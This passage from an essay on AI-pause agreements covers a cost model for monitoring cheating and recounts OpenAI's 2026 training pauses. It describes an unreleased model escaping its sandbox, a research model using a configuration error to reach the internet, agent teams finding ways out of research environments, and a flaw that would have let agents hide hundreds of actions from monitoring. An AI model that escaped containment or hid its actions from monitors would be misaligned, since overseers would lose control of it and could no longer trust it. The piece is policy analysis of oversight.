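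As the response time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which also rules out an agreement at the original cost.

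In this model, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower from cheating at the start of the pause has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. This result depends on the values Gan chose for survival and control, and he had no evidence to guide those choices. He warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

The more reliable lesson is that inspectors must get faster as a pause goes on if computing power keeps growing. This matters for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. In Gan's example, the agreement would extend to 25.5 months if both countries committed to the same safety research. Limiting new chips should also help, since growing computing power shortens the time available to respond.

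### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

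The second pause followed an incident in September in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

The two weeks and the 11 days together make up less than 5 percent of an 18-month takeoff. That figure overstates the delay to the frontier, because other companies could continue. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company that pauses alone could waste years of work and fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this, and the company still launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

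During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. That much technical work in a short time supports Kovarik's point that AI can multiply the safety work people do in a month.

Other steps took longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the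 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. A government that relied on public statements to monitor the pause would have learned 22 days late that it had ended, a delay twice as long as the pause itself.
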